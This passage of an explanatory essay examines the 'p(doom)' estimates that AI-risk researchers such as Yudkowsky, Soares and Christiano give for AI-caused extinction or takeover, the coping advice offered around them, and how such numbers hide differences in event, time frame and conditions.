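Very few respondents appeared to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. Of those surveyed, 29% were troubled by hopelessness or depression and 22% by fear of death, so the problems most closely tied to doom were less common among them than the ordinary problems of a demanding job. Postdoctoral researchers report comparable strain. In a *Nature* survey of 7,600 postdocs, 51% had considered leaving science because of work-related mental health concerns. The two surveys asked different questions, but the comparison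 makes it harder to blame the strain on high estimates of extinction risk.

Greenberg's survey also wasn't designed to test that explanation. It covered people working on factory farming as well as AI, and people with something to say about distress may have been more likely to respond. To learn whether pessimism reduces effort, a researcher would need to ask people how likely they think doom is and follow their work over time, or give different groups different messages.

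Some of the respondents Rodriguez (2026) interviewed said that starting concrete work had reduced their anxiety. This suggests that a reachable goal can help people by giving them something useful to do, even if their view of the odds stays the same.

### Later advice on living with a high estimate

Less than two weeks after Yudkowsky's post, *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* offered advice to readers shaken by that month's events. It told them to think for themselves, be gentle with themselves and avoid rash or unilateral action. The same writer, by then a parent, published *A Slow Guide to Confronting Doom* in April 2025. This longer guide compares the situation to having a loved one with a terminal illness, except that everyone is ill. It recommends tolerating painful feelings without changing one's beliefs to escape them, and continuing to enjoy meals, friends and children. It calls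 useful work "creating space for miracles", which is close to Yudkowsky's idea of being ready for good luck.

The guide also identifies a kind of self-deception that the dignity framing does little to prevent. Uncertainty is unpleasant, and a person who has already decided that everyone will die has less to fear from more bad news. The writer felt tempted to raise their own p(doom) for this reason, and thought that depression made every forecast gloomier. *Dying Outside Part 2*, a speech written for the Secular Solstice (a winter gathering popular with LessWrong readers), likewise treats despair as an error of reasoning as well as a moral failing. Its speaker thinks humanity's chances are pretty good but finds that the phrase "death with dignity" clears the mind, so the phrase evidently doesn't appeal only to pessimists.

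The journalist Ozy, who interviewed people for the magazine *Asterisk* about coping with AI doom, found the prospect of having only five years left very upsetting. The interviewees thought this naive, because everyone already copes with the possibility that a car accident or cancer will cut their life short. AI makes this old problem considerably worse. One reader wasn't consoled, because they had specific problems to solve and a backlog of work to write up, and the main harm to such a person is the lost time.

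In *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), Yudkowsky described three methods he uses to cope. He considers going mad as the world ends a cliché, and declines to write himself as that character. He tries not to make the end of the world a story about his own feelings. He also decided to stay sane, which he does by refusing to rehearse the expectation that he will break down. None of the three methods involves counting dignity. He doubted that almost anyone could copy them, and published them only because a colleague on LessWrong, Raymond Arnold, asked him to. Arnold said that the advice to choose not to be melodramatic had helped him. Another reader objected that people may not know what a sane response would be, particularly if they had found meaning in leaving something behind for a world that would outlast them. Yudkowsky's doubt that others could copy his methods brings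 him closer to Bensinger's position than he was in the 2022 post, which recommended one outlook to everyone who shared his pessimism.

Rodriguez uses a method similar to Ladish's. She lets herself feel sad about the possible futures in which nothing she does could help, then acts as though her work can help. Yudkowsky warns against assuming convenient things, but this assumption is safer than most. Suppose there is a 90% chance that no effort matters, and otherwise one project would raise the chance of survival by two percentage points and another by one. The overall gains are 0.2 and 0.1 points, so the first project is twice as good whether or not she counts the hopeless cases. She would go wrong if she assumed that a particular project would work, or forgot that some projects do harm. She would also need to include the 90% chance when deciding how much of her life to sacrifice, because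 ignoring it makes the benefit look ten times larger than it is.

Greenberg agreed that a small chance of success was enough to act on, and told her that anyone certain of doom was overconfident. He recommended the attitude of a patient who accepts that she will probably die but does everything she can to improve her odds. He argued that fear prepares people for short bursts of action but wears them out if it lasts for years.

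Optimism can also stop people working on safety. Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job in December 2025 because he thought current methods were enough to keep AI under human control and saw "no point" in more speculative alignment research, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*. A month later David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The lower estimate applied even if alignment research made no further progress.

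## What MIRI's people have said in numbers, and why Yudkowsky objects

Dalrymple could announce that his estimate had fallen because he had already published a higher one. MIRI's people have given far fewer figures to compare, and the best-known ones all measure different things.

| Published | Person | Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Soares | 5% | Chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI |
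| 2021 | Five MIRI researchers | 66% to 98% | Chance that the future is drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intend |
| 2022 | Yudkowsky | "0% to 0%" | Chance of survival before and after a project that doubles it |
| 2025 | Soares | At least 95% | Chance of extinction if current trends continue |
| 2025 | Yudkowsky | 99.5% | Chance that AI kills the reporter he was talking to |

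### Soares in 2014 and the 2021 survey

The 2014 figure is the *Financial Times*'s paraphrase of Soares, who had not yet become MIRI's executive director. Bensinger repeated it in April 2022 to show that MIRI had long been pessimistic, but he acknowledged that the paraphrase might be inaccurate. The figure leaves out some ways of surviving, such as developers never building advanced AI or building a kind that needs fewer safeguards than Soares expected, so it is not equivalent to a p(doom) of 95%.

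According to Bensinger, Soares gave humanity a double-digit chance of success for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, because he was impressed by how cooperative and well informed some of the key people seemed. He became gloomier again when the political situation worsened and he decided that those people understood less than he had thought. If the two figures measured the same thing, the rise from 5% to at least 10% was slightly more than one bit.

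In 2021 Bensinger sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 of them answered. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research. He then asked how likely it was that the same loss would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. One person's answers can be very different, since someone who thinks no feasible amount of research would make AI safe might answer 10% to the first question and 90% to the second.

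Five MIRI researchers replied, and their answers to the second question were 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. The average, 80%, doesn't represent anyone's view, since three answers were 70% or lower and two were 96% or higher. The researchers who said 70% saw a 30% chance of avoiding that kind of failure, fifteen times the 2% implied by the highest answer. Bensinger cited the answers to refute the idea that everyone on MIRI's research team put the chance of success below 5%. He warned that the five might be more pessimistic or more optimistic than the rest of the team, though he didn't think the team's opinions had changed much in the following year.

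These answers are not quite p(doom) figures, because the future can lose most of its value without humanity going extinct. A researcher who expected AI to keep humans alive but powerless would count that as a loss, so her answer to Bensinger could be much higher than her probability of extinction.

### What Yudkowsky has put a number on

Yudkowsky was reluctant to state probabilities well before p(doom) became popular. In a 2021 essay criticising forecasts of advanced AI's arrival based on comparisons with biology, he called naming particular years "cognitively harmful". He had avoided putting numbers on his hunches because he worried that the numbers would be "stupider" than the hunches if he relied on them. He also worried that dates were bad for people's mental health. Still, he conceded that his behaviour seemed to reveal a distribution for AI's arrival with a median well before 2050.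 He gave no probability that AI would kill everyone.

The "Death With Dignity" post came a few months later. After p(doom) had caught on, a user called Orthonormal told Yudkowsky on X that the term was a predictable outgrowth of the post, which had described success in terms of remote log odds. Yudkowsky replied that the post was about changes in log odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, which reproduces the exchange, partly agrees with Orthonormal but mostly blames a culture of putting probabilities on things. One reader there recalled people in the San Francisco Bay Area annoyingly asking about p(doom) before "Death With Dignity" appeared.

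Yudkowsky's denial is correct in a narrow sense, because the post never states his probability of survival and counting bits doesn't require one. But the post opens by calling it "obvious" that humanity won't solve alignment. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, begins by quoting that line. The post's phrase "from 0% to 0%" also implies a rough number. Someone who rounds to the nearest whole percentage point writes 0% for anything below 0.5%, so a chance that doubles and still rounds to 0% must have started below 0.25%. Taken literally, the phrase implies a probability of doom above 99.75%. Bensinger said that Yudkowsky did not mean it literally, so it isn't an estimate, but readers could reasonably infer a probability in the high nineties.

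People who collect p(doom) figures often list Yudkowsky's as above 95%. The clearest origin for a number that high is a remark he made in conversation. *A.I.’s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025), a *New York Times* profile, begins with its reporter recalling that Yudkowsky, at their first meeting, put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5%. The reporter heard this directly, so it is decent evidence that Yudkowsky will sometimes name a figure. But the anecdote leaves out what the figure assumed and how seriously he offered it, so it is poor evidence of a considered estimate.

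The difference between "above 95%" and 99.5% is also larger than it looks. At 95% the odds of survival are 1 to 19, and at 99.5% they are 1 to 199, about ten times worse. On the scale Yudkowsky recommends, the two are 3.4 bits apart.

### How Soares answers interviewers

Soares gave many interviews around the book's publication in September 2025, and he usually described the odds in words. But he had given *The Times* of London a figure that summer. According to *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says*, a PanARMENIAN.Net report, he said extinction was "at least 95%" likely if current trends continue, and compared humanity to a driver heading for a cliff at 100 km/h.

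Some news coverage soon dropped the condition. TASS's *Ex-Google, Microsoft engineer says risk of humanity's demise due to AI* opens with the same figure but doesn't mention current trends. Its headline also changes "at least" to "as high as", which turns a minimum into a maximum. PanARMENIAN kept the condition in its text but left it out of the headline. Anyone who read only the headlines would have thought Soares was giving his overall estimate, not his estimate of the risk if nobody changes course.

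Elsewhere Soares was less exact but not vague. In *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Mounk asked him what the book's title meant, and he answered that if anyone builds superintelligence, the most likely outcome is that everybody dies. He told RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025) that someone born today probably has a better chance of being killed by AI than of finishing high school. Since most children who survive do finish, this implies a probability of around one half or more within about 18 years. That is almost a p(doom) for a set period, though the comparison with school makes it sound less like a forecast.

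In *Interview with Nate Soares*, Raskin suggested that Soares couldn't be claiming 100%. Soares agreed that nobody ever has 100% and said he would take some bets on the question if there were a way to. "I expect to die from this," he said, calling it his top guess. He also said there was "plenty of hope that we live", because world leaders might understand the danger and shut the work down. These statements are compatible if he was predicting his death while allowing that people could still choose to prevent it.

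Together with the figure in *The Times*, they also give some indication of his overall estimate. Suppose he puts extinction at 95% if current trends continue and at almost nothing otherwise. If he thinks extinction is more likely than not, he must give the trends at least a 53% chance of continuing, because 0.53 × 0.95 is about 0.5. But a "top guess" can be less likely than that if it only has to beat several rival guesses, so the calculation is at best a rough guide to his view.

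Soares prefers words to percentages. In *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, Greenberg (2025) asked him about common misconceptions. Soares named the idea that he was warning of a tiny risk that deserved attention because the stakes were high. He thinks even the word "risk" suggests an unlikely event. He said that people in a car speeding towards a cliff don't discuss "gravity risk". A percentage could encourage the same misunderstanding by drawing attention to the chance that nothing happens.

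Soares also doesn't need a number of his own to argue for a halt. Bateman and Soares (2025), in *Will AI Kill Us All?*, discussed the estimates of 25% or 30% that some people in the field give, which Soares thought were too low. At a summit that autumn, he called odds of up to 25% "wildly optimistic", according to *Is humanity on a collision course with AI?*. But he argued that a city would close a bridge with a 25% chance of collapsing and build a better one. If that comparison is sound, his argument also works with his opponents' numbers.

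He offered Raskin a test instead of a number. If a system better than humans at every mental task ran for a week without taking over, that would violate his best model, though not all of his models. If it ran for five years and people were still alive, he would admit he had been wrong. The test is more informative than a percentage in one respect, because it specifies what would change his mind. But nobody can run it without building the system he thinks would kill everyone.

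### No known rule at MIRI

MIRI doesn't appear to have published any rule about whether its staff may give probabilities. The closest thing is Bensinger's 2022 statement that it doesn't dictate researchers' p(doom), which leaves them free to hold any figure and doesn't discourage them from sharing it. Bensinger used the term freely himself, and in 2023, two years after his survey, he made a chart on which people could record their views on many separate questions about AI. Yudkowsky's dislike of the practice is therefore his own, and Bensinger has put considerable effort into collecting the kind of estimates Yudkowsky would like people to stop exchanging.

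Bensinger also defended people who state high estimates. When a commenter complained that MIRI's recent pessimism had caused confusion, Bensinger suspected the commenter of wanting stricter standards for pessimistic views than for optimistic ones. He argued that high and low p(doom) are both claims about the world and deserve the same scrutiny. The commenter replied that Bensinger had misunderstood. Their complaint was that Yudkowsky had expressed an extreme view without explaining what had made him more pessimistic, and they said a number alone would not have fixed that.

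### The five objections

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* also reproduces the thread in which Yudkowsky set out his case. He wrote that he had spent two decades yelling at people nearby to stop trading made-up "AI timelines" at parties. Just as they seemed to be listening, they invented p(doom) and began trading that. He thinks the two fill the same psychological role, though he considers p(doom) slightly less absurd as a marker of identity. He gave five reasons for objecting to it:

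1. The estimate people need is conditional on what humanity does.
2. People who give the same number may have wildly different models of what will happen.
3. The estimates are rough log odds, and a mind may suffer from having to express its intuitions that way.
4. Most people haven't had the basic training in calibration and prediction markets that they would need to give a meaningful figure.
5. In practice the number works as "some sort of weird astrological sign", which makes it harder to think without pressure about the underlying facts.

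In his fifth objection, Yudkowsky concedes that the various factual questions ought "finally and at the very end" to add up to a guess about how things will go. So he objects to people starting with that guess.

More careful questions could address the first two objections, training could address the fourth, and better manners could address the fifth. The third would apply even to a skilled forecaster answering a precise question in private.

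### Whether numbers distort thinking

The third objection is that an intuition can contain more information than the number a person produces from it. Suppose an experienced engineer feels uneasy about a bridge before she can say why. If her manager insists on a probability of failure, she may say 20% because it sounds serious without being alarmist. The danger is that she may then reason from the 20%, multiplying it by the cost of a collapse or adjusting it slightly when a new crack appears, and stop consulting her unease. Yudkowsky was worried about this step in 2021, when he feared what would happen if he put weight on the numbers.

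The problem is worse near certainty. Moving from 99% to 99.9% changes an estimate by less than one percentage point. In log odds, the scale Yudkowsky uses, it is a change of 3.3 bits, which is more than the change from 50% to 90%. Few people can feel the difference between 99% and 99.9%, so someone who has to choose between them will probably pick the one that sounds right.

One reader in the discussion of the thread compared a probability to the output of a computer program. A programmer may run an unfinished program to look for errors but ignore the value it prints. Similarly, this reader sometimes works out a probability to clarify the reasons behind it, then goes back to those reasons. The reader pays attention to the number only if it comes out about the same on several attempts, and keeps numbers out of LessWrong posts because about half of the comments would be about them.

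The reader was answering a critic who had often seen Yudkowsky take this position but had never read a longer defence of it. The critic thought such a defence would have to outweigh two obvious benefits of numbers, clarity and the ability to check estimates against each other. Suppose a researcher says that superintelligence is very likely to arrive soon, that it would probably kill everyone, and that humanity's overall chances are about even. These claims sound consistent in words. But if she puts the chance of superintelligence arriving soon at 80%, the chance of extinction if it does at 90%, and the chance of extinction if it doesn't at 5%, her overall probability of extinction should be (0.80 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.05), or 73%. At least one of her estimates has to change, because 73% is inconsistent with even chances.

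The check doesn't show which one. She may have given too little thought to the 90%, in which case "about even" was the better judgement and replacing it with 73% would make her view worse. In a 2008 essay about when to use probabilities, Yudkowsky advised against producing numbers by non-numerical methods, but he granted that turning a gut feeling into a probability can help people spot inconsistencies, even if it doesn't show them how to fix them.

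That earlier position seems better than a general refusal. If numbers can reveal a contradiction but can't be trusted to resolve it, a person should write them down, look for conflicts and then rethink the reasons. The critic similarly suggested teaching people how numbers mislead and adding descriptions of how events might unfold. The critic also suspected that Yudkowsky objects to stating credences at all. Yudkowsky's remarks about a final guess and his own median suggest a milder view, and if he did tell a reporter 99.5%, he doesn't always follow the stricter one.

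The third objection is mainly evidence about how one person's mind works. Yudkowsky says in the thread that this is why he doesn't force himself to think in such terms, and he may well be right about himself, but other people think differently. One commenter constantly estimates the risk of AI takeover under various assumptions to decide which situations to prepare for. This commenter thought it would be "crazy" to discuss that risk without ever giving a bottom-line figure, and found it especially odd that someone with such strong opinions on the subject would refuse to give one.

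Neel Nanda, who studies the inner workings of neural networks at Google DeepMind, had simpler reasons for declining when an interviewer asked for his p(doom). He said he wasn't particularly confident in his answer. He also objected to the custom of asking for quick guesses, which he thought made the numbers seem more important than they are. The first reason wouldn't apply to Yudkowsky, who is very confident that things will go badly, and an unsure person could still give a wide range. The second is closer to Yudkowsky's fifth objection. Giving a range wouldn't address it, because even a vague figure helps keep the custom going.

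### The minimum-policy question

Yudkowsky suggests that, instead of p(doom), people ask each other, "What is the minimum necessary and sufficient policy that you think would prevent extinction?" He thinks the answers would reveal more about how people expect the world to work. Someone who answers "safety tests before release" must believe that tests can detect the danger and that companies would respond. Someone who thinks no policy is needed can say so.

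Soares told Greenberg that the world needs a global ban on research and development aimed at superintelligence. Governments would monitor specialised chips and large data centres, and would let existing AI systems keep running but prevent the training of new ones. A listener can tell from this proposal, but not from the figure "at least 95%", that he thinks the hardware is still easy enough to find, current chatbots are tolerable and safety work by the companies won't be enough.

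A reader of *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* said the minimum policy depended on what it would take to build a dangerous system. If it would take far more computing power than today's leading models use, the minimum was a permanent worldwide halt, enforced by China and the United States through a military treaty. If a training run costing less than $50 million would be enough, perhaps no policy would be sufficient. Another reader said concrete proposals had settled his argument with a friend about the value of free speech. They were getting nowhere until he described the mechanisms he wanted on social media, and then they quickly agreed.

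Other readers found the question hard to interpret. One asked whose policy Yudkowsky meant. It could be a United Nations treaty, an American regulation, a change of mind among the most influential people at the leading AI companies or a decision by a charitable funder. A person might think one of these would work but have no hope for another. The same reader objected that looking for one sufficient policy encourages dramatic proposals, when several modest measures might be enough together. Someone replied that a set of measures can count as one policy, though the question's wording may still encourage dramatic proposals.

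The words "necessary and sufficient" cause a further problem. If either a treaty or a major advance in alignment would prevent extinction, neither is necessary, because the other would do. The only necessary policy would be to achieve at least one of them, which is unhelpful as advice. One reader proposed asking instead for a minimal sufficient policy, one that would work but would fail if any part were removed. This avoids the problem and lets people name several alternatives.

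Deciding what counts as preventing extinction is harder. One reader asked whether the policy should leave a 50%, 10%, 1% or 0% chance of doom. Another recalled Yudkowsky saying he would accept any solution that brought the risk down to 50%, though the wording of his question suggests a much stricter standard. Readers proposed thresholds such as a risk no greater than that of nuclear war, or one low enough that AI would no longer be civilisation's top priority.

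A defender of the question thought this objection was needlessly intellectual. When someone says a door needs a new hinge, the defender argued, nobody objects that the hinge only makes a working door more probable. The critic replied that doors are much easier to understand than the future. In 1920, the critic argued, it would have been more useful to ask which policies would best support peace, and how, than to ask for the minimum policy that would stop Germany from invading France within 50 years.

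The critic's version is easier to answer and still makes people explain how they think the world works. But it might miss a disagreement that Yudkowsky's version can expose, about whether the measures people support would be enough. To settle that, they have to say how much risk they would accept, and the natural way to do so is with a probability. Two people could both answer "a global halt" while one expects it to reduce the risk from 95% to 50% and the other from 10% to 1%. They would support the same treaty, but the first would still think humanity had only an even chance of surviving.

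## What a single doom number tells a listener and what it hides

Two people who both say they are worried about AI may be thousands of times apart in how likely they think disaster is, and a listener can find this out with one question. Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast Doom Debates, asks his guests for their p(doom) for this reason. He says more than a third of them reject the range of 10% to 90% for the chance of extinction. Some object to giving such an event a probability at all, and others offer a figure like 0.1%. He accepts that if everyone's estimate were between 10% and 90%, arguing over 30% or 70% would waste the conversation.

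Shapira thinks the answer may provide only about one bit of useful information, which is what someone learns from a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. His estimate is about right, because if a third of guests fall outside the range, learning whether a new guest does provides 0.92 bits on average. He values that bit because a guest's policy views often follow from it.

### Sorting people by their answer

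One of his examples is Doom Debates' *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball* (2025), a debate about whether to ban superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Tegmark, an MIT professor who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wanted companies to prove their systems safe in advance, as drug makers must. Ball, who helped draft America's AI Action Plan, wanted governments to respond mostly to problems as they appear. After more than an hour, Shapira asked for their probabilities of doom. Ball said about 0.01%, and Tegmark said over 90%. That gap explained much of their disagreement, since a rule that slows a useful technology looks very different to someone who puts the risk at 0.01% than to someone who puts it above 90%.

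Shapira concluded that the two men's policies were "totally downstream" of their numbers, and predicted that they would propose similar policies if both moved to 25% or 40%. He is probably partly right, because Ball said that any licensing regime carries a high burden of proof, and a higher risk would help to meet it. But Ball also thinks such regimes lock in mistaken assumptions, may make technology less safe, and could make tyranny, the outcome he fears most, more likely. If he came to think the risk was 25%, he might want governments to do more and still oppose the agency that Tegmark wants.

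The two also answered different questions. Ball's 0.01% was the chance that AI systems take control of the world and kill large numbers of people. Tegmark's 90% was the chance that humans lose control if governments don't regulate. He called himself quite optimistic overall, because he doesn't expect China to allow a race to build something nobody can control. The two clearly disagree about the danger, but these numbers don't show by how much.

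*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends asking for someone's p(doom) to decide what to discuss next. If an employee of a leading AI company answers below 1%, the writer explains the basic arguments for danger. If the employee answers 80%, the writer skips them and discusses what someone in that job should do. Either answer also invites the question "why?". The writer doesn't think the number is much use between two people who already know the arguments, and doesn't recommend spreading the term.

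This works well for high answers but less well for low ones. The essay assumes that someone who answers below 1% is probably unfamiliar with the arguments or missing something obvious, but Ball had just spent an hour discussing them. Low answers can also have different explanations. One critic understood the AI researcher Joshua Achiam to put the chance of misaligned AI killing everyone by 2032 at about one in a million, and had to ask whether Achiam thought the technology would arrive later, would be too weak to take over, or would cause harm short of extinction. The right reply depends on which of these he believes.

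Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, prefers to ask for reasons first. In a 2026 essay against p(doom), he imagined a gloomy man who starts out putting the odds of extinction at 99 to 1. He then learns of a promising alignment technique and lowers them to 9 to 1. If you ask for his p(doom), he says 90%, and you learn that he is a pessimist. You learn more by asking what changed his mind, because he knows of something that improved the odds of survival elevenfold, or by about 3.5 bits. Harms finds that conversations about reasons become productive faster and that people spend less time marvelling at each other's conclusions. But asking for the number, as Shapira does, takes a few seconds and helps him identify whose reasons he most needs to hear.

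### What people hear in words such as "likely"

A speaker who avoids numbers has to describe likelihood in words, which listeners often misunderstand. For example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90% and "very unlikely" for those below 10%. According to Fordham University, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed more than 11,000 people in 24 countries sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the wording was meant to convey. Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%. The public's average reading of "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014).

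People therefore interpret both phrases as closer to 50% than the official scale does. On that scale, the odds of a "very likely" event are at least 81 times those of a "very unlikely" one, but on the public's reading they are only about three times as high. If people interpret claims about AI the same way, they could easily miss a gap like the one between Tegmark and Ball.

Budescu's team found that people understood the phrases better when numbers accompanied them, but it matters where the numbers appear. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested 924 people on sentences from American intelligence reports. They measured how far each reader's range for a phrase overlapped with the official one. The official range for "very unlikely" is 5–20%, so if a reader answers 1–15%, the two ranges share 10 of the 19 points they cover together, an overlap of 53%. The average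 overlap was 32% when people saw the words alone and 66% when the official range followed in brackets. Putting the ranges in a linked table or a pop-up note helped much less, so defining "likely" in a glossary doesn't solve the problem.

Experts also disagree about what probability words mean. *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters surveyed in Scotland took "likely" to mean a probability of 50% or less. One thought that "likely" triggering meant 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. The study suggests that some forecasters may call even a 10% chance of an avalanche high. Extinction is far worse than an avalanche, so someone who calls it "likely" could have an even smaller probability in mind.

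Describing a probability in words can affect decisions even when people understand the words correctly. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, gave 200 people in Britain lottery tickets that might win £2 and asked for the lowest price at which they would sell. Some people learned their chances in words, such as "likely", and others in numbers, such as 75%. When the chances were medium or high, people given only words would sell for less, even if they had interpreted the words correctly. They couldn't be sure their interpretation was right, and people tend to dislike bets with unclear odds. This may not carry over to extinction, because the experiment was about winning money, and earlier research suggests that people may not dislike unclear odds when facing losses.

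None of these studies tested vivid statements like Soares's "I expect to die from this", which probably conveys a high probability better than "very likely" does. It would be harder to find equally clear words for 20%, or for the difference between 20% and 60%. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends that most people give a range, because "probably" means different things to different people and a range doesn't imply more precision than they have.

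Some defenders of p(doom) say that "50%" is no vaguer than "I'm worried about AI". Harms agrees that both are vague, but thinks the number does more damage because people don't notice its vagueness. Someone who hears "40%" may think they have understood, while someone who hears "I'm worried" knows they have learned little and may ask what the worry is.

### Extinction, takeover or a wasted future

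A comment on *Stop talking about p(doom)* gives an imaginary example. Alice and Bob both think AI will probably take power away from humanity, and neither is especially worried that it will kill everyone. Alice counts the loss of power as doom and says 90%. Bob counts only extinction, so he says 5% and adds that building AI is worth the risk. Alice concludes that he thinks humanity will almost certainly stay in charge, but he puts the chance of losing power at 95% and accepts that in exchange for the technology. They mistake a disagreement about whether losing power would be acceptable for one about what will happen.

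Real people differ at least as much. Harms has met people who thought AI might well kill 99.999% of humanity but keep a few thousand alive for study, and who therefore gave a p(doom) of about 0%. Sorting people by their answers would group them with the optimists.

Other estimates include outcomes in which nobody dies. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limit what it could achieve. Vladimir_Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, points out that this covers a future in which AI leaves humanity the Solar System and keeps the billions of other reachable galaxies for itself. Most people would not call that doom. Some people also include nuclear war, engineered diseases or climate change in their figure, so a listener may mistake a fear of bioterrorism for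 a fear of AI.

Christiano, the alignment researcher who defended bits of dignity, showed in 2023 how much a doom probability depends on the event it refers to. People kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and he answered several versions of the question at once. He defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete.

| Event | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
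| Most humans die because of an AI takeover within 10 years of powerful AI | 11% |
| Humans build AI systems that take over | 15% |
| Most humans die for any reason within 10 years of powerful AI | 20% |
| AI takes over, including later systems that other AI systems build | 22% |
| Humanity irreversibly damages its future within 10 years of powerful AI | 46% |

Christiano could honestly have given any of these figures as his p(doom), although the highest is more than four times the lowest. The 46% is the sum of the 22% chance of takeover, a 9% chance that most people die in another way, such as a more destructive war, and a 15% chance of other permanent mistakes, such as a lasting dictatorship. The table also shows that he saw about an even chance of most people surviving a takeover. He thought AI systems might care about humans a little, which could be enough to keep people alive.

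One reader, who put the chance of losing most of the future's value at 80–90%, had thought Christiano's estimate was closer to 20% than to 50%, and learned from the list that the two of them disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano warned against reading too much into any of the figures. He said he might answer 33%, 50% or 66% to the same question on different days, and that only the 15% had much to do with his work.

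How much precision a listener needs depends on what they are deciding. Whether the chance that everyone literally dies is 10%, 50% or 90% would matter a great deal to Bob, but Christiano said it made little difference to his own priorities, since a world run by AI systems that didn't much care about humans would be bad enough to work against in any case.

### By when, and under what conditions

A p(doom) also needs a time frame. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists people who mean the next five to ten years, others who mean the next 80 to 200, and the podcaster Lex Fridman, who apparently means the whole future. Even "this century" can mean the years left until 2100 or the next hundred. If AI had a constant 1% chance of causing extinction each year, the total risk would be about 10% over ten years, 52% over the 74 years from 2026 to 2100, 63% over a hundred years and 87% over two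 hundred. Four people who all accepted the 1% could each give a different one of these figures and seem to disagree.

The cutoff date makes a large difference to the estimate of someone who thinks today's chatbots won't lead to superintelligence but that whatever eventually replaces them will be hard to control. That person could give a very low probability of doom by 2030 and a high one by 2100. The date matters less if someone expects superintelligence within a few years and thinks humanity's fate will be settled soon afterwards.

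King's other readings of the term are conditional. Some people mean the chance that humanity dies shortly after someone builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Others mean the chance that it dies shortly after someone builds superintelligence. These people might argue about whether chatbots can develop into AGI, how quickly AGI would lead to superintelligence, or how hard superintelligence is to align, but they can't tell from the number which of these questions they should be discussing.

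Two more invented forecasters show why this affects policy. Ana thinks there is a 42% chance that someone builds superintelligence this century and a 95% chance of doom if they do. Ben thinks there is a 95% chance that someone builds it and a 42% chance of doom if they do. If neither sees any danger from AI otherwise, both have the same p(doom):

Ana: 0.42 × 0.95 = 0.399, or about 40%

Ben: 0.95 × 0.42 = 0.399, or about 40%

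A treaty that made superintelligence ten percentage points less likely would lower Ana's total probability of doom by 9.5 points and Ben's by 4.2. Safety research that made superintelligence, once built, ten points less likely to cause doom would lower Ana's total by 4.2 points and Ben's by 9.5. If the two cost the same, Ana should prefer the treaty and Ben should prefer the research.

This comparison assumes that the same effort removes the same number of percentage points in either case. A treaty that halved the chance that anyone builds superintelligence would halve both totals, and so would research that halved the danger. But Ana and Ben would still have a reason to disagree about a ban. Ben thinks humanity has a 58% chance of surviving superintelligence and enjoying whatever benefits it brings, so he would give up a lot under a ban. Ana thinks the chance is 5%, so she would give up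 much less.

Shapira and Harms found a similar difference in *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a discussion about designing AI that lets people correct it. Harms stressed that his 80–95% chance of doom assumed companies keep charging ahead. Jeremy Gillen, a former MIRI researcher, gave 90–99% on the same assumption. Shapira said his own figure was only 50% because he had already averaged over the futures in which humanity pauses and those in which it doesn't. He may be no more optimistic about the technology than Harms is. If he thought doom was 90% likely without a pause and almost impossible with one, a 44% chance of a pause would bring his figure to 50%.

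A listener who doesn't know the condition can also misread a change of mind. In another invented example, a forecaster thinks an international treaty would cut the probability of doom from 90% to 5%. At first she gives the treaty a 20% chance. After a successful summit, she raises that to 70%:

Before: (0.80 × 0.90) + (0.20 × 0.05) = 0.73, or 73%

After: (0.30 × 0.90) + (0.70 × 0.05) = 0.305, or about 31%

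Her p(doom) has more than halved, although she has learned nothing new about AI. Someone who saw only the two totals might think researchers had made progress on alignment, and even that the treaty was less necessary. She could prevent the mistake by giving the 90% and the 5% as well.

*Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* also recommends separating the chance of doom if someone builds superintelligence soon, using present techniques, from the overall chance. This fits Yudkowsky's demand for estimates that depend on what people do. But a reader objected that nobody will build superintelligence with present techniques, because they will have changed by then. The first estimate could therefore be much higher than the real risk, and people would mistake it for a forecast of what will happen.

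The conditions behind an estimate are hard to state, even for people who try. Christiano thought the chance of an AI takeover was 22% given realistic efforts to prevent one and perhaps 50% without any policy effort. A reader gave at least 95%, but for cases in which people try to prevent disaster and their measures prove inadequate, a condition that is more pessimistic by definition. Christiano still thought that part of the disagreement was real, because he had not seen a convincing argument that takeover was the strong default. He also wasn't sure what "no policy effort" would mean, since companies would take some precautions simply to make a good product.

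Defenders of p(doom) can reply that people should just say what their number refers to. One reader of Harms's essay gives the chance that everyone dies within a generation of superintelligence, then adds that other bad outcomes are also likely. That one sentence removes most of the confusion about events and dates. Harms doesn't object to sharing numbers once both people know what they refer to, so he and his critics are close on this point. They disagree more about whether anyone should give an overall forecast of something that people can still change.

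### Forecasting something people can change

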